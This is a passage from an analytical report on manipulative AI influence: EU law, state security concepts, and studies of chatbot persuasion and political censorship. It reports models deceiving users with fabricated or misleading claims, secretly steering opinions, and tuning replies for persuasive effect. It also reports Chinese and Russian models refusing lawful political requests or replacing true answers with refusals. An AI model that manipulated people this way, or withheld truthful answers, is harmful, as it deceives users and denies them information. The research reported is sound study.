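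One of its examples is an AI toy that praises a child for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The toy might do this without lying or hiding anything. Another is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes. An algorithm that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically count as exploiting them, but it may if the provider knows that it discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it.

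The short list of vulnerabilities excludes loneliness and grievance because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them may still break the general ban on manipulation. Many of the users most attached to companion chatbots may be lonely adults with no disability and an ordinary income. In their cases, a regulator would also have to prove that the chatbot impaired their decisions.

### Where lawful persuasion ends

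The European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but gives accurate information, is open about the aims of the system and leaves people able to judge for themselves. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions to give them better support if the customers know it is doing so. It is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer a higher price when they are most likely to pay.

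Consent can determine whether a technique is prohibited. For example, the Commission would allow an app that teaches a language with subliminal cues if users know about the cues and freely agree to them. Compliance with data protection law also counts in a company's favour. Advertising, including personalised advertising, is not manipulative in itself.

The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by who benefits, which is less convincing. It writes that manipulation often serves the manipulator at the target's expense, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. Plenty of honest persuasion doesn't align them. A charity that persuades someone to give away a month's salary leaves the donor poorer, and a candidate who wins a voter over with sound arguments may gain far more than the voter. If regulators gave this test much weight, they could end up judging whether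 people had been wise to agree. The tests of openness and accuracy avoid that problem, at least when the facts are clear.

### Why political persuasion may escape

Suppose a party's chatbot identifies undecided voters who are anxious about money and misleadingly tells them that a rival's pension reform would make them lose their homes. Thousands switch sides and the party wins. The chatbot has deceived these voters and impaired their judgement, and a vote is a decision. But it is hard to identify anyone who has suffered significant harm of the kind the Commission describes. The voters are no poorer or sicker for having changed their vote. The defeated candidate has lost a job, but a regulator would struggle to treat losing an election as a financial injury. If the new government later cuts pensions, somebody would have to trace that loss back through a budget, a parliament and an election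 to the chatbot.

In its comparison of the AI Act with EU data protection law, the Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that profiling people for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm.

The guidelines give some support to the opposite view. The European Commission says that harm to individuals may combine with harm to society, and it lists elections among the sensitive contexts in which false information from AI is likely to have serious consequences. It also gives the example of a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. The harm in that example is the injuries that could result. A campaign that changed only votes would be a much weaker case, although the Court of Justice could still decide that damage to an election harms the voters as a group.

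A separate EU regulation on political advertising fills part of the gap. Advertisers may target political messages online only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to let them use, and they must disclose how they use AI in this targeting. They may not build profiles from especially sensitive data. According to the Commission, complying with these rules helps keep targeted political advertising within lawful persuasion. The rules still leave considerable room for misleading messages to voters who have consented to the use of their data.

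The gap has an advantage because a ban on manipulative political argument would require an official to decide which campaign messages impair voters' judgement. That official might work for a government standing for re-election. Critics of epistemic security raise the same objection to certifying news sources.

### From the single user to society

A second set of rules in the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, security or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how a company can do this. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law.

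Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at large numbers of people at once or at the few who make especially important decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

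The Code's concept of manipulation is very different from Article 5's. Under the Code, changed beliefs are enough, even if nobody acts on them. The Code also lists persuasion as a possible means of harm, while Article 5 does not cover lawful persuasion. Its main concern is damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and the duty arises from what a model could enable, before anyone has misused it. The party chatbot that may fall outside Article 5 is therefore nearly a standard example of manipulation under the Code.

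Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code writes scenarios, such as a campaign that uses the model to hold private conversations with a million voters. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable even with safeguards, the company must not proceed. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

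The Code lets each company choose what it measures and what threshold it sets. EPD (2025), a European organisation that supports democracy, argued that the risk list should name concrete threats to elections, such as AI-generated calls that discourage people from voting. That would make the scenarios easier to write, but it would not define "distortion". If an AI system held a million honest conversations and changed the result of an election, it would have targeted a large population through persuasion. To say whether it had distorted their beliefs, a company would need a view of what those people ought to have believed, or at least of how they ought to have decided.

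### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies began setting limits of this kind before the Code appeared, and they disagree about whether persuasion needs one. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that drove one user to suicide could break Article 5 while falling far short of this threshold.

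OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" in that category. The company reserves the framework for risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm would be severe and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

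OpenAI's approach makes some sense if harm from persuasion builds up slowly, because the company would have time to notice and respond. But it can't observe conversations with models that others have downloaded and run themselves, and successful covert campaigns go unnoticed. DeepMind's approach requires a judgement before release, but it depends on laboratory tests that may be a poor guide to a real election.

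Both companies signed the Code in 2025, and it limits their freedom to set their own approach. For risks outside the four that every signatory must assess, the Code lets a company use other criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable (Samwald et al.). It allows no such exception for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four. OpenAI therefore has to define tiers for manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office, regardless of which risks its own policy tracks. Companies can revise their own policies at any time, as OpenAI did, so the European commitment may last longer.

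### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's alert *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The Commission formally adopted its guidelines in July 2025 (BioDiritto, *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025). National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

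A wider phase of enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the bans on manipulation and exploitation among the rules to be enforced from that date, a year after the penalties formally took effect. Chatbots must now also tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and companies must label deepfakes. These disclosures address one kind of deception, but a user who knows that a companion is artificial can still become dependent on it.

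The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The maximum percentage is less than half the one for breaking Article 5, even though the rules for general-purpose models deal with harm to whole populations. The office may also find it hard to check companies' work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026.

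Lawmakers have since added to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the new text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the test for intimate images of an identifiable person is whether that person gave free, specific, informed and explicit consent. A regulator doesn't have to show significant harm or a distorted decision. The Commission's example of a chatbot that steers a smoker with subliminal cues doesn't make consent a condition, so the smoker has no comparable protection.

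## Who counts as the victim and who as the manipulator

Whether an AI system has wronged anyone depends partly on what a government or court is trying to protect. Consider four cases:

- A companion app flatters a lonely adult until they depend on it.
- A foreign state runs chatbots that pose as ordinary citizens and criticise a government. They use only accurate facts but leave out everything in the government's favour.
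- A government-approved chatbot steers citizens towards official positions.
- A newspaper harshly attacks a country's AI industry.

For each concept, the table shows how someone who accepts it would probably judge whether there is harm, who suffers it and who is to blame.

| Case | Psychological security | Cognitive and ideological security | Epistemic security | Manipulation of individual choice |
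|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Yes. Victim: the user. To blame: the company, if it acted maliciously | Yes. Victims: the user and the social order. To blame: the company | Hardly any, unless many users stop consulting other sources | Yes. Victim: the user. To blame: the company |
| Covert foreign chatbots | Yes. Victims: the population and the state. To blame: the foreign state | Yes. Victims: the population and the party. To blame: the foreign state | Some. Victim: the public, which can't judge the source. To blame: the foreign state | Possibly. Victims: readers deceived about who is speaking. To blame: the foreign state |
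| Government-approved chatbot | Possible in theory, rarely in practice | No. The chatbot counts as protection | Yes. Victim: the public. To blame: the government and the developer | Yes for many philosophers, rarely in law. Victim: the user. To blame: the government and the developer |
| Newspaper attack | Yes, if the paper deliberately distorts the facts. Victims: the industry and society. To blame: the paper | Yes, if the paper is foreign. Victim: the country. To blame: the paper and the government supposedly behind it | No, unless the paper invents or recklessly misreports facts | No |

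### True but hostile speech

The concepts differ least on the companion app. The Russian entry is conditional because Pashentsev's threat levels require malice, and a company that trained its app to keep people talking may have wanted only revenue.

The difference between the concepts is clearer with the covert chatbots, because everything the chatbots say is true. The Russian and Chinese concepts define manipulation by its effect. Pashentsev and colleagues warn that constant deception can make people distrust even official sources, and that this could threaten China's stability. But accurate criticism could have the same effect if officials had been lying.

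Under epistemic security, the chatbots do some good as well as harm. A reader who learns that a minister took bribes knows more than before. But if the reader mistakes 500 posts written by one foreign agency for the independent conclusions of 500 strangers, they will overestimate how many people agree. The obvious remedy is to reveal who runs the accounts and leave the facts online. A government that wanted to protect its own standing would have more reason to delete the posts.

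The newspaper's attack is the clearest example of speech that psychological security condemns and epistemic security protects. Pashentsev and colleagues classify media attempts to "sow doubts about China's ability to develop AI technologies under sanctions" as first-level threats, along with efforts to convince Chinese developers that they cannot work successfully under the Communist Party. A journalist could honestly hold either opinion, and later events would help show whether the forecast about sanctions was right. Under epistemic security, such criticism is part of how a society assesses claims about technology. It doesn't manipulate individual readers either, because they know they are reading a newspaper and can disagree with it.

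### When the home government does the persuading

Pashentsev's network accepts in principle that a state can manipulate its own people. The report on the BRICS countries by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting says that manipulation of the public consciousness ensured Hitler's victory in the 1933 Reichstag elections. Hitler was already chancellor when Germans voted that March, so this is an example of a government manipulating its own population.

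The network is much less willing to apply the idea to present-day governments. When Pashentsev and colleagues classified George Soros's speech about China as a first-level threat, they noted that it accused the Chinese state of using AI maliciously against citizens. If that accusation counts as an attack on the population's psychological security, investigating whether it is true becomes hard.

Ideological security makes it even harder to blame the state, because a chatbot that promotes the party's positions is doing what the concept requires. This is already a practical issue. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that by November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration that China requires before a public launch. Registration does not prove that a chatbot is biased, but several research groups have tested the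 answers such systems give.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. Many questions concerned events censored on social media or people who appear in Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. One Chinese model misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Unlike a refusal, this answer gives users no sign that they need to look elsewhere.

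The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were probably not just worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause but caution that their study cannot prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of politics more directly by changing only the place names and the word for the government in otherwise identical requests. In the 216 prompts, a citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China but only 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy. For example, the Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

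Four American models in the same experiment refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country. They were also more likely to refuse requests about Chinese politics, then, although the effect was much larger in the models from Chinese developers.

Across all settings, the Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government. These refusals look more like a precaution against any unofficial political organising than an attempt to promote official positions, because a chatbot designed only to promote those positions would have helped.

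The Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Researchers who count only refusals, or who test only in English, will miss much of this steering.

### Russian models and the limits of the evidence

In May 2024, Russian officials complained that the country's chatbots were too evasive. Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential human rights council, was surprised that the assistants made by Yandex and VKontakte would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the massacre of civilians in Bucha, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). The Moscow Times also reported that former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets.

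By January 2026, Yandex's assistant, Alice, was less evasive in Russian. For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation on Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In Russian, Alice refused none of the questions and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers. In English, it refused 86% of the questions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reported that when Samokhodskyi asked in English whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre, Alice first gave a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal.

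The replaced answer is striking because it shows that the system could produce the truth, which something then took away from the user. The percentages are weaker evidence, since 86% here means six of seven questions. In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi says that the audit was not meant to prove intent or causes. The audit therefore can't show whether the officials' complaints in 2024 had any effect.

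Other studies suggest that Chinese models differ. Ozerov (2026) found in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that some criticise the government openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered that it does, and that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively. But the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and found that only 17 to 41% of their answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

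These results depend on what researchers count as bias. Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" includes agreement with official positions, so a model could score as biased for repeating a true official statement.

### Western models and harm without an identifiable victim

Western chatbots can also favour a foreign government without anyone telling them to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this might happen. They found that more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a large public training set, 1.64% of the total, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

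They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. In another test, nine research assistants compared translated answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government than the answer to the English version 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was close to 50%.

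Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Models prompted in a country's own language tended to give answers more favourable to its government where media freedom was lower. This is only a correlation, and it could partly reflect what people in those countries sincerely write. The Llama experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, but nobody outside the big companies knows exactly how they train their models.

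If state media is the cause, blame is hard to assign. The government wrote the news to influence its own citizens, perhaps before chatbots existed, and the American company collected it with the rest of its training data. Nobody used AI maliciously, but under epistemic security readers are still harmed because they receive a government's message without knowing its source.

Regulators enforcing a law that protects individual choice may be unable to identify any victims. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that leaves out most criticism of a minister, and 1% of them come to support the minister as a result. The chatbot has changed 100,000 people's opinions, but a regulator applying Article 5 of the EU's AI Act could not tell who those people are, let alone show that they had suffered significant harm.

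The Russian and Chinese concepts avoid this problem because a whole population can be the victim. But they tend to treat the population and the state as a single thing to protect, which makes it hard to accuse the state of harming the population. Epistemic security separates the two, but a public can't file a complaint by itself, and a government agency acting on its behalf might have to investigate the government it belongs to.

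### Does a security framing license censorship?

Officials who present influence as a threat to the nation can win support for exceptional measures, and a vague definition of harm lets them choose the targets. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Pan and Xu quote, prohibit content "harming the nation's image". An accurate report about a poisoned river could harm that image, and officials would not have to show that it misled anyone, because the injured party is the nation.

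Companies may then censor more than the government needs. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that could help people organise, partly because rulers can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from criticism. But the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when the user was not trying to organise anyone.

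When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to sort requests instead of fulfilling them, three correctly classified such requests as non-mobilising 95% of the time. A plausible explanation for the refusals is that a developer risks more by answering a forbidden question than by refusing a permitted one. Liu and colleagues could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as training data or general safety training.

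Defenders of the Russian and Chinese concepts can reply that every state restricts some kinds of influence, as the European Union does with manipulative AI and Britain with foreign interference. Critics also accuse Western governments of policing opinion, and some have called Britain's planned disinformation centre a "Ministry of Truth".

Some Western proposals concern what chatbots say about politics. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute ranks dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*. The ranking's 14 categories include the history of NATO, a subject on which historians can reasonably disagree. Samokhodskyi wants European institutions to monitor AI systems' narratives continuously and to discuss "false balance" with Western developers.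 He uses the term for presenting an established fact as one opinion among several, which the four Western chatbots in his audit did in 5 to 19% of their answers.

Samokhodskyi says chatbots should stay neutral on contested matters such as taxes and immigration. It is also reasonable to object when a chatbot treats Russia's invasion as a matter of perspective. But a government that gave developers a list of settled facts would gain influence over which questions chatbots treated as open. Samokhodskyi also compares Western chatbots with Voice of America's Cold War broadcasts to Soviet citizens, and regrets that restrictions keep the chatbots out of countries such as Belarus. Chinese writers who accuse the United States of colonising minds could quote this as evidence.

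Restrictions in Western models give the reply some further support. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined how 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, while Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported on a study in which major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

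Russian academics also accuse Western models of political bias. Baysha and Trofimov (2026) analysed a report that ChatGPT wrote on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and warned that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a West-centred view of the world. That is plausible in general, but a single report can't show how ChatGPT usually answers.

The reply refutes the view that only authoritarian governments try to shape what chatbots say, but it doesn't show that all restrictions are equally bad. Developers and users can ignore the Estonian ranking, while Chinese companies need approval before offering a service to the public. People in Britain can also call the planned centre a Ministry of Truth in the press. A useful test of any restriction is whether people may openly argue that the government is the manipulator.

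### Freedom of thought

Human rights law protects the individual, whoever is trying to influence them. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought. The treaty lets governments limit how people manifest their religion or beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but not what they think. Governments may not suspend Article 18 even in a national emergency. Article 19 adds a right to hold opinions without interference.

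This makes the government-approved chatbot one of the most serious of the four cases, because the treaty primarily binds states. The person's right is the same whether the influence comes from their own government, a foreign one or a company, although a company is usually bound only by the laws that states adopt. The newspaper's attack is, by this standard, ordinary free expression.

The covert foreign chatbots are harder to judge. Article 19 also protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", so readers have a claim to the accurate criticism even though it comes from abroad. A government may restrict expression to protect national security, but only by law and only where necessary. Exposing the false identities would interfere less with readers' rights than blocking the criticism.

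A claim based on freedom of thought also wouldn't have to show the significant harm that the AI Act requires, because improper interference with a person's ability to form an opinion is itself a wrong. But the treaty doesn't say how to distinguish interference from persuasion, which also changes what people think. A court would still have to define manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. It would also need evidence that the influence reached the person who complained, which is hard to find when a chatbot has slightly shifted the opinions of millions.

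China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so a Chinese citizen who believes that a state-approved chatbot has interfered with their thinking cannot rely on it as binding law. Russia is a party to the treaty, but this has not stopped Alice from repeating the Kremlin's account of the war.

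## What studies of AI persuasion show

Each concept of harmful influence rests on an assumption about what AI can do. For psychological and cognitive security, the assumption is that AI can unsettle a whole population, even to the point of panic or unrest. For epistemic security, it is that AI can damage a society's means of telling true from false. For laws on manipulation, it is that AI can bypass or impair a person's judgement. Ideological security needs the weakest assumption, because AI threatens it by talking people out of the party's views, whatever the method.

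### What one conversation can change

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are British. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points relative to a control group. This is a shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 40 to 49 is still mildly opposed.

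In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from interaction over a single generic message, but their sample was much smaller.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who had a strong incentive to persuade, since the best could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

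| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
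| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. AI can therefore change what people do as well as the opinions they report, at least when the action is immediate and costs little.

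The contest took place in writing, which favoured the AI because it could produce a 294-word reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

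Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had voters chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Voters whose bot supported the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by roughly two to four points. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* But the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They mostly made people feel a little warmer towards a candidate they still opposed.

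Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining AI effect is small, but because it lasted for months, it is probably not just politeness towards the researchers. If one in twenty adults in a country had a single conversation of this kind, average opinion would have moved by about a tenth of a point ten months later.

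### Why facts do not fit the definitions

The AI's main technique was to state many facts. In the 2025 study, the researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

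Personal data helped much less. The researchers gave some models a participant's opinion and reasons, sometimes with details such as age, gender and party, but this added less than half a point on average. Chinese accounts of cognitive warfare start with AI systems that profile each user, and the European Commission's guidelines also emphasize tailored messages. The experiments suggest that profiling matters less than these documents imply, although a survey form reveals less about a person than months of private conversation would.

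A law that defines manipulation as hidden influence would probably miss persuasion that works even when people are warned about it. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes AI effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the warning. Removing the AI's instruction to persuade, while still letting it supply facts and counterarguments, also made no detectable difference. The AI became clearly less effective only when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

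Labels don't seem to help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. A label that attributed a political message to AI did not make it less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. These results give little reason to expect the EU's new duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system to weaken persuasion, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

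AI persuasion can be a concern even when readers see every claim, because they may have no time to check them. A conversation of about 14 minutes with 37 claims averages one every 23 seconds. Google DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires evidence that survives the target's scrutiny, and readers can scrutinize very little at that pace, so such a conversation may not meet the definition.

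Michael Klenk's idea of manipulation as careless influence fits better. In one part of the 2025 study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless of whether its arguments were good. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small model that can run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

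There is some evidence against the idea that speed overwhelms people's judgement. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. People may add the arguments up, the AI may eventually make the one argument that matters to them, or they may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are close to ordinary reasoning, while the third is the kind of mental shortcut that a manipulator exploits.

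### Persuasion and accuracy

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate, which is the most worrying result for epistemic security. The 2025 study checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

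Falsehoods do not seem to have made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model under pressure to produce many facts runs out of good ones. If so, a developer could make a persuasive model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

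In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in AI persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers, who had told the models they could lie, found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy theory than after it had debunked one.

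Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. Corrections reversed the false beliefs. Models told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while the false arguments had little effect on them. People may privately half-believe a conspiracy theory without passing it on, which limits the harm to others.

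A rule requiring chatbots to be accurate would still let them mislead people. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that arguments built on accurate claims can "still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot that lists twenty true defects of a vaccine and none of its benefits would pass a fact-check but leave its users worse informed.

These experiments support the idea behind epistemic security within a single conversation. They don't show that a society is losing its ability to sort true from false, because outside the laboratory people also have newspapers, doctors and sceptical relatives. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and test whether they still believed true reports more often than false ones.

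### Covert argument over eight weeks

Laboratory studies also guarantee that participants have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, and most experiments measure only acceptance. The advantage of AI shrinks when the cost of reaching people is included. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, quotes the paper's estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods.

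In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

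Eight weeks of secret argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary between people), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

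This result counts against the theory that the most dangerous influence is hidden, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes an argument weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and few people chat with an AI about economic policy every day. When people raise a political subject, a biased chatbot may sway them quickly. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes an experiment in which such chatbots often persuaded people by changing how they framed the topic.

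The study also covered only one policy, and its participants could read and hear other views. A state-approved chatbot in a country with a censored press slants its answers on many topics, and its users have fewer ways to find out what it omits. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect there would be much larger than one point, or small because the censored press has already done most of the persuading.

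### Emotional dependence

A companion chatbot might impair a person's judgement without making any argument, by becoming too important to them to give up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known controlled trial. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

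People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial provides stronger evidence about the chatbot's design, because the researchers assigned the use of voice or text and the type of conversation. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

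The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it. It also didn't test whether dependent users are easier to persuade, which is what a security official would care about. Dependence is a political risk as well as a personal one if lonely users will believe whatever a companion chatbot says about an election, but otherwise it is a consumer problem like gambling.

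### Campaigns in the real world

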